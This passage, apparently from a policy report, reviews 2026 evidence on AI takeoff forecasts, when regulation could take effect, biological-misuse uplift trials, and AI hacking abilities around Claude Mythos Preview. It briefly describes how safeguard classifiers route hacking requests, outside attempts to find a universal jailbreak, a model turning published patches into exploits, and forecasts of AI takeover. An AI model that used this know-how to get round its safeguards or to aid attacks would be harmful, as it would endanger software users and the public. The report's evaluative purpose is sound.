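Kokotajlo and colleagues put many numbers into their scenario so that they could check them later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at about 75%, which by the same arithmetic moves the takeoff to between August 2027 and the end of 2028.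 This is some evidence against the original dates but very little against the mechanism. The mechanism would be in doubt if a laboratory handed nearly all its programming to AI and its models improved no faster than before.

### Measuring the length of tasks

The trend in task length has held up well. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, up from about five. Within weeks METR measured a new model's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative, though she didn't take the exact measurement literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

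These errors affect the trend less than they affect any single model's time horizon. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent pace.

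Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in the early data may have come from models passing through this easy range. But models' time horizons have since grown from one hour to about 12, where difficulty does rise with length, so the easy range can't explain the recent growth.

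On 20 November METR updated its time horizon plot using much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, while work that needs judgment lags behind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised.

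### Measuring AI's share of AI research

Task length concerns only the first step of AI 2027. Evidence on the second step comes from inside the companies, and it disagrees.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. The baseline was March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

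The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

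Anthropic's own figures are more dramatic, but they don't directly measure the pace of progress. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. By the third quarter the company's figure was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). If a 45-fold increase in code goes with a doubling in the pace of progress, code is a very poor measure of progress. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, but this estimate relied on ratings by its own models. In May METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because people are bad at judging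 how much AI speeds them up.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of assigned two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, with task length measured by how long a person would take. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to dispute the forecasts. Extrapolating METR's measurements, he estimated that the best models of September should complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. For real work, he derived figures of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and nine minutes from Google's, so the extrapolated figure was 133 and 177 times as large, respectively. He attributes the gap to the benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a computer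 can grade.

Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. A job that takes one of those researchers 12 minutes could take a newcomer an hour or more. OpenAI's numbers also fit METR's curve badly. With k at 1, agents that succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks should finish about 21% of three-hour tasks, less than half the share OpenAI reported for that range. Inside a company, agents seem to fail at many short jobs and succeed at many long ones, perhaps because vague instructions and missing context matter more than length. Naam is right that a benchmark horizon isn't the length of job a company can safely delegate. His comparison is weaker evidence that AI isn't speeding up research, because an agent that fails half the time still saves work if its failures are easy to spot.

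Google DeepMind's evidence most directly challenges the second step of AI 2027. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more compute and investment.

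Anthropic and Google DeepMind could both be right, because Anthropic may have automated more. The methods also differ, since METR tried to separate AI's contribution from other causes while DeepMind looked for a change in a trend. AI could be contributing even if the trend is steady, because research gets harder as the easy ideas run out and AI may be making up the difference. But a steady trend does suggest that automated coding alone doesn't produce a visible acceleration. The picture became less clear on 29 November, when The News International published *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains.

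Even if the doubling at Anthropic is real, it does not show how long the feedback loop will continue. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating to superintelligence. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of chips for experiments stops extra labour from helping at all, but that shortage could still limit progress later.

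### How the forecasts have moved

Forecasters have mostly brought their dates forward during 2026. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by the spring. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues brought their forecast further forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best researchers without AI.

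The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been sceptical of short timelines. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he explained that AI's progress in fields with checkable answers and METR's assessment had changed his mind. The forecasting group Sentinel also revised its date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a slower path, debated Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

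| Forecaster | Earlier in 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Its most bullish member gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Likely in 2027; 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away | AI matches the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 |
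| Sentinel | Superhuman AI in 2031 | About 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, in the debate | | Over 50% chance before 2029 of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert |
| Ege Erdil, in the debate | | About 20% chance of the same; median of 2040 for full automation |

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, is more worried about losing control of AI. In lectures in Toronto in November he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, and a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

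These numbers are for different events, so averaging them would be a mistake. They are also not independent, because Lifland and colleagues call METR's assessment their single biggest source and Patel cites it too. Part of the agreement among forecasters therefore comes from one study, and the best evidence in that study is secret.

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's estimate into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI (2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74), which they calculated was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given this less than a 4% chance by November, which is a reason to distrust the old model but also to be careful with its replacement. Their simple extrapolations then gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. One extrapolation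 tracks "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments. Ten days later, METR reported that no model had designed a useful evaluation, a finding that bears on this ability.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) responds to a reader who uses AI every day at work and saw nothing like the progress described. Patel agreed that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their value in most jobs, but his forecast depends on AI research being unusually easy to automate. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the wider economy for several years while the AI Futures Project is right about a few laboratories.

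### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide before anyone can settle when severe harms would come, so they face the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, said the dilemma arises because AI's abilities can improve suddenly, while good evidence of harm takes years to collect. Supporters of early action add that governments' power to restrain AI may weaken over time.

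Opponents of early rules reply that acting too soon can also be a mistake, because laws are hard to undo. A law creates offices, consultants and compliance departments with an interest in keeping it, and legislators seldom return to a subject they think they have dealt with. The European Union's compute threshold gives this argument some support, since it was still unchanged in July 2026 although it covers more models than the Commission's outside experts advised. But the threshold's excess breadth mostly means more paperwork for a few large companies, whereas a mistaken ban on open-weight models would do far more harm. The risk that bad rules will persist is therefore a much stronger reason to start with rules that do little damage if they are wrong than to have no rules.

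Bengio and colleagues also describe ways to ease the dilemma. A government can decide in advance which safeguards will apply if particular evidence appears, or it can require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. With either approach, new findings can change how a law applies without another vote, though someone still has to choose the tests.

### Which laws could arrive in time

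The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce it against general-purpose models in August 2026, 63 months later. California's SB 53 took about a year from its introduction to its entry into force. If similar efforts began in December 2026 and took as long, they would finish on these dates:

| Route | Time taken | Finish if begun in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
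| Voluntary accord, from signing to the deadline for hiring auditors | 3 months | March 2027 |
| State disclosure law, as with SB 53 | 12 months | December 2027 |
| The same, counting the vetoed SB 1047 as the start | 23 months | November 2028 |
| Broad statute, as with the AI Act | 63 months | March 2032 |

The figure for the AI Act somewhat overstates how long it takes to regulate general-purpose models, because the original proposal had no chapter on them. The time from the political deal of December 2023 to enforcement was about 32 months, and a statute that took only that long would be ready in August 2029. The figure for California's SB 53 understates the time needed, because its drafters could build on a failed bill and an expert report.

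If the AI Futures Project is right and a superhuman AI researcher arrives in mid-2027, no new statute following either model would be ready. Governments would have to use powers they already hold, such as the Commission's right to inspect and restrict models or the American export rules, which can take effect on the day they are published. Sentinel's date of 2028 leaves barely enough time for a state disclosure law. If Patel's date of 2030 is right, such a law would be ready two years early and a fast statute a few months early. Under Erdil's median of 2040, even a law as slow as the AI Act would have been in force for about eight years by then.

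These comparisons use the date of a technical milestone. Harm from misuse could come earlier, and harm that depends on wide adoption would probably come later. A law also needs time to work after it takes effect. California's first public summary of incident reports will come at least a year after SB 53 took effect, so anyone who wants to learn from such reports should allow two years.

A median also doesn't show how much of the risk comes early. Spread evenly over the 25 months to the end of 2028, Erdil's 20% chance of an intelligence explosion comes to almost ten percentage points a year. Someone who accepts his estimate, the more sceptical of the two debaters', and proposes to wait a year for better evidence is therefore accepting a roughly one-in-ten chance that the explosion comes first. An explosion isn't the same as a catastrophe, but it would be a bad time to start drafting regulation.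 Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge, and that society needs a workable plan in either case.

Some policies make sense on both forecasts. Incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, outside inspectors with real access, and public money for fixing software flaws would help within a year or two and would cost little if progress turned out to be slow. In 2025 Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others from the two camps published a joint article in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed on transparency, auditing and reporting, and on governments building the capacity to follow what happens inside AI companies.

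The case for other policies depends on when severe harms would come. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they don't think companies are on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If AI is a normal technology, a pause would delay its benefits for little gain. Waiting for mature technical standards before passing any binding law is sensible if severe harms are 15 years away, but reckless if they are two years away.

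A rule with a trigger is a compromise between these positions. Legislators could pass strict duties now that apply only if, say, AI more than doubles a laboratory's pace of progress. Companies already set similar triggers for themselves, and the main difficulty is telling whether a model has met one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a threshold like that had legal force, an assessor would need the right to see the evidence, and someone other than the company would have to decide whether the models had crossed it.

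## Biological misuse: company safeguards and trials with novices

AI companies have already acted on triggers of this kind for biological weapons. Every safety framework that a frontier developer had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The main reason is that a virus can spread far beyond the people it first infects, so one successful attack could do far more harm than most other crimes.

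Biological misuse may also come with less warning. Fraud and hacking happen every day on a small scale, and defenders learn from each case. But a failed attempt to make a biological weapon may never come to light, and the first successful one could be a disaster. People who would otherwise wait for firm evidence of harm therefore often make an exception for biology. The American reporting rule of 2023, for instance, set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

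The same lack of cases makes the risk hard to estimate. Google DeepMind said in November 2025 that its estimates of harm were highly uncertain because there was so little historical data. Anthropic calls AI-assisted biological attacks a low-probability, high-impact risk and says its staff disagree about how large it is.

### When developers could no longer rule it out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic had ruled out that its previous model could seriously help someone with a basic scientific education make a weapon capable of mass harm. It could no longer rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model could give such help. Under these safeguards, separate programs scan users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow class of dangerous information. Anthropic also uses more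 than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model, including limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold it.

Anthropic based this decision on two kinds of test. On written questions about laboratory problems in virology, Claude went from scoring below leading experts to scoring comfortably above them within a year. Anthropic also ran a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some participants had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had eight to ten members and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and had far fewer critical failures, though the groups were too small to measure the gain precisely. The institute found no comparable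 trial at the six other developers it reviewed.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. In the *ChatGPT agent* system card, a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks, OpenAI put the product in its "High" category for biology. The category is for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and was acting as a precaution.

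In OpenAI's tests, its models beat the average human score of 40% on 350 questions about failed virology experiments, but they all scored below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs on 108 questions about errors in published laboratory methods. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with the model. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but that some of its mistakes could still set a partly experienced user back by months.

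*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised OpenAI for acting before it had proof. Epoch AI judged that the companies' tests were not strong evidence that amateurs could make biological weapons. It still thought Anthropic's precautions were largely justified, because the danger was still plausible after the tests.

By autumn 2026 Anthropic was treating its best models as if they had passed this threshold. It was less clear whether they had passed a higher one, which a model passes if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon. In September Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not passed the higher threshold.

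Some of the evidence pointed the other way. In a defensive exercise, five teams, each with a biologist and an AI specialist, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weak original ideas, its poor strategic judgment and its tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would notice. An outside review by MCNAIR found that the decision depended mostly on these exercises with people rather than automated tests.

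Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce what teams had done with it in 16 hours, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above three out of ten for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but wanted to know what score would have changed it.

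OpenAI again rates GPT-6.2 Astra, also released in November, "High" for biology, but now puts it in the top category, "Critical", for hacking (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the model independently and found mixed changes and no distinct jump in biological ability (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

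Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Suppose groups of 100 novices attempt a harmless project that needs the same skills as a dangerous one, and 12 people succeed in the group using a developer's new model. How much the model has added depends on the comparison group.

| Comparison group | Successes out of 100 | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
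| Internet without AI | 6 | 6, so success doubles |
| Internet and an open-weight model that anyone can download | 10 | 2 |
| Internet and the developer's previous model | 11 | 1 |

The comparison with the internet measures how much AI has added in total, which helps a government decide how much to spend on defences. The comparison with open-weight models is more useful for deciding whether to release a single model, because withholding the new model would prevent only two of the 12 successes.

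Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large change. If ten releases each raise the success rate by a fifth, the rate rises about sixfold, although no single release looks alarming. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its decision in July 2025, saying that each recent gain might seem minor but that together they could put a model over the threshold.

Anthropic aims its stricter safeguards at help beyond what was possible without language models, so its trials use the internet as the baseline. Researchers also must choose whether to leave the safeguards on. A trial without them measures what a criminal could do after stealing the model or getting around its safeguards, but it overstates the help that most users could get from a well-protected model.

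### What the controlled studies found

RAND, an American research organisation, and OpenAI published early trials in 2024. RAND asked 36 people of varying expertise to write attack plans using the internet, with or without one of two AI models. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND used public models, which sometimes refused to help. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and gave some of them a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point scale, accuracy scores with the model were 0.88 points higher for the biologists and 0.25 higher for the students, but neither difference was significant. Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4 had a design similar to RAND's, so its much larger effect suggests that the models had become more useful, although removing the safeguards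 probably helped too.

Written plans don't show whether anyone could carry them out. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no benefit from AI. Even participants who had only the internet did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that lack of practical skill might be less of an obstacle than many experts thought, though the tasks were basic.

In a later, much larger trial with harder tasks, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the non-profit Active Site randomly divided 153 novices into a group with internet access and a group that also had AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted laboratory tasks that resemble parts of making a virus, using a harmless substitute. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the participants had all the equipment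 but few instructions, and had to work out the methods themselves. The AI group could use leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, with the programs that block dangerous answers switched off.

About 5.2% of the AI group (roughly four people) completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (roughly five). A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, so the trial rules out a very large benefit but not a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better at growing cells, needing less time and fewer attempts. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

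Novices gained much more on written and computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study reports this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.5.

The one exception was a long written virology test, on which the AI group scored slightly lower (0.534 against 0.582). *Novice Uplift?*, a sceptical commentary, argues that this was the only test closely related to dangerous work and that the others were too harmless to reveal much about weapons.

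Trials with trained biologists have produced clearer gains, at least in written plans. Anthropic reported a trial with 33 participants in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. No published trial has measured how much AI helps experienced biologists in a laboratory.

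### Why good answers can produce few results

A written test measures knowledge, but laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to judge whether cells look healthy. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

Longer projects also have more points at which they can fail. Someone with a 40% chance of completing each of three independent tasks has only a 6.4% chance of completing all three. An assistant that improved the chance on each task by a factor of 1.4 would raise this to 17.6%, so modest help at every step could produce a large gain overall. The low completion rate in the AI group is evidence against a gain that large across all three core tasks in 2025.

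How people use the models also limits the benefit. One of the people who ran the laboratory trial reports that 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the AI, although a photograph might have helped it diagnose a problem (METR 2026). In the study of written and computer tasks, the models alone often did better than novices using them. One reason may be that novices miss the models' mistakes. In Anthropic's September tests, people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward.

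### Overstated danger or outdated trials

Sceptics can point to several warnings that went further than the evidence. The laboratory result surprised most of the biologists and professional forecasters whom the researchers had asked to predict it, and some then lowered their estimates of the risk. A company that says it cannot rule out a danger may mean only that its tests are too weak to do so. Restrictions justified this way could last indefinitely without anyone showing that the danger is real. The safeguards also sometimes block legitimate biologists.

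People who worry more reply that the laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025. Developers released four new frontier models during the eight weeks it ran, and many more have followed. In written planning, results went from no detectable benefit with 2023 models to a large benefit with 2025 models. Laboratory results could change in the same way a few years later, but nobody has published a trial of similar size with newer models.

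Trials with novices may also be testing the wrong people. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, argues that AI agents let experts design and test far more possibilities than before. A trained biologist starts much closer to success than a novice, so less help could be enough. But there are far fewer trained biologists than novices, and most of them have strong reasons not to misuse their skills.

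The sceptics are right about novices using the models of mid-2025, since those models helped novices less in the trial than experts had expected. The trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, and almost none about skilled users. The written trials give some reason to worry about skilled users, but they can't show how much of the gain would carry over to laboratory work.

### What a decisive trial would look like

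A decisive trial would have to be larger. The table shows roughly how many people a trial would need if 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, as in the Active Site trial. The estimates assume two groups of equal size, the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

| Success rate with AI | Participants needed in total |
|---|---|
| 21.6% (15 points higher) | About 160 |
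| 13.2% (double) | About 630 |
| 9.2% (1.4 times as high) | About 3,300 |

The 2025 trial was therefore about the right size to detect a rise of 15 percentage points, METR's example of a larger benefit that a future trial might find. It was much too small to detect a doubling reliably. A third group with an open-weight model would show how much of any gain came from AI that people can already download.

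The trial should use current models, give participants time to learn how to use them, and include people with laboratory training. Experts would be harder to study, because they are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. Before the trial starts, the organisers should publish their predictions and agree with companies or regulators on what action would follow each result. Otherwise either side could explain away a result it disliked.

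Money is a minor obstacle to running these trials. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than half a percent of the $500 million spent on computation for a frontier training run, and adding another model to a trial is cheap once the participants are in place. But the trial took four people more than a year. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside the quicker tests companies do before each release.

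With that schedule, some models would be in use for months before any trial had tested a similar model. METR considers this tolerable for a closed model when misuse is unlikely, because its developer can tighten the safeguards after a bad result. It does not consider it tolerable for releases that cannot be reversed, so the developer of an open-weight model would need the result before publishing the parameters.

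## Claude Mythos Preview and the arrival of AI hacking

The developer of a closed model can choose who uses it. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of how well it could hack. It gave access to organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

### How Anthropic released the model

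Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

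Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its hacking ability to its skill at programming and reasoning. Any developer trying to improve a model's programming could therefore also improve its ability to hack. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon and planned to develop safeguards in the meantime.

On 22 May, in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards for such a model. Eighteen days later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use and said its safeguards were now strong enough. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how programs like those that screen for biological weapons pass requests about hacking to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Only Glasswing members received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model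 without the hacking safeguards.

Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, a method that lets someone use a model as if it had no safeguards. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks nobody can rule out universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people using them, and keeps all traffic for 30 days to help detect them.

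A federal export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend both models on 12 June, and the Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026). In September OpenAI similarly staged access to its Astra model. It rated the model "critical" for hacking and at first limited the strongest abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

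### What independent testers found

A hacker has to find a flaw in software and then exploit it by making the software do something its owner never allowed. Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but its advantage in finding them is less certain.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Because there were only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

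The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Results were also still improving when the model reached AISI's limit on inference compute, so an attacker who spent more on compute might do better with the same model.

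In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because early tests used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Glasswing members received. The stronger version also completed a second AISI simulation, based on industrial equipment, that the model had failed in the first evaluation.

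The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also funded far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview reported five problems in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Mozilla, by contrast, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

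The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was harsher in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calling it simply untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and criticising Anthropic for withholding the details. Epoch AI's verdict of "unclear" fits the public evidence better. Epoch AI credits Mythos Preview with fewer false alarms, which matters because people have to check each report.

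The model still overstates the severity of software flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared its ratings with those of the people who maintain the software. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

### Recorded flaws and actual attacks

None of these tests measures harm. The closest thing to a running count of harm is the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, together with lists of those that attackers are known to have used. The catalogue gained more than 100,000 entries in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). This was more than specialists had expected. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) cited a forecast of roughly 66,000 for the whole year,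 already 46% above the original forecast.

The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge in recorded flaws to AI, but known attacks grew more slowly in the first half of the year. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that recorded flaws rose by 45% compared with the previous six months, while flaws newly known to be exploited rose by 10%, to 495. Those 495 equaled 1.4% of recorded flaws, down from 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to discover. Garrity concluded that the warnings had been overhyped relative to the evidence, and that the effect so far was real but modest.

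Clubic reported that the share of flaws exploited was still near 1.4% in November. Because the total was growing fast, the number of exploited flaws was too. If the November figure counts flaws in the same way, about 1,400 of 100,000 had been exploited, nearly three times the number for the first half of the year in less than twice the time.

Neither figure is a good measure of damage. A flaw counts once whether attackers used it against one website or a million, and a third of the flaws exploited in the first half were in systems for managing websites, many of them in small WordPress add-ons. The figures also exclude attacks that rely on stolen passwords or deceived employees. Evidence of exploitation often surfaces months after a flaw becomes public, so the share for recent flaws will probably rise.

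Another weakness of the 1.3% figure is that it covers only flaws that researchers found with AI and reported. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI doesn't report it, and when someone discovers the attack, the catalogue doesn't record whether AI helped. The data are therefore evidence against the idea that defenders' AI discoveries have mainly helped attackers, but they don't measure how much attackers use AI themselves. In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies still warned that organisations had only months to prepare, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported.

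### The backlog of fixes

Finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone fixes it. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, and the projects had patched 75. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

The gap between reported and fixed flaws has since widened. In early September Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed and 2,096 as reported but not confirmed fixed. In November VulnCheck counted 217 fixed and 4,866 awaiting confirmation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The ledger probably understates the number of fixes, because Anthropic rarely updates it and some projects patch flaws without announcing it. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches in September, and Garrity could not resolve the discrepancy.

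Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Customers of a security tool that Anthropic released in the spring patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a model weaker than Mythos Preview. So the backlog is largely due to a shortage of people in open-source projects, and money for maintainers might reduce it more than a better model would.

Users remain vulnerable even after a patch is finished, because attackers can learn about the flaw by reading the fix before users install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before the updates reached users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

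### How long defenders have

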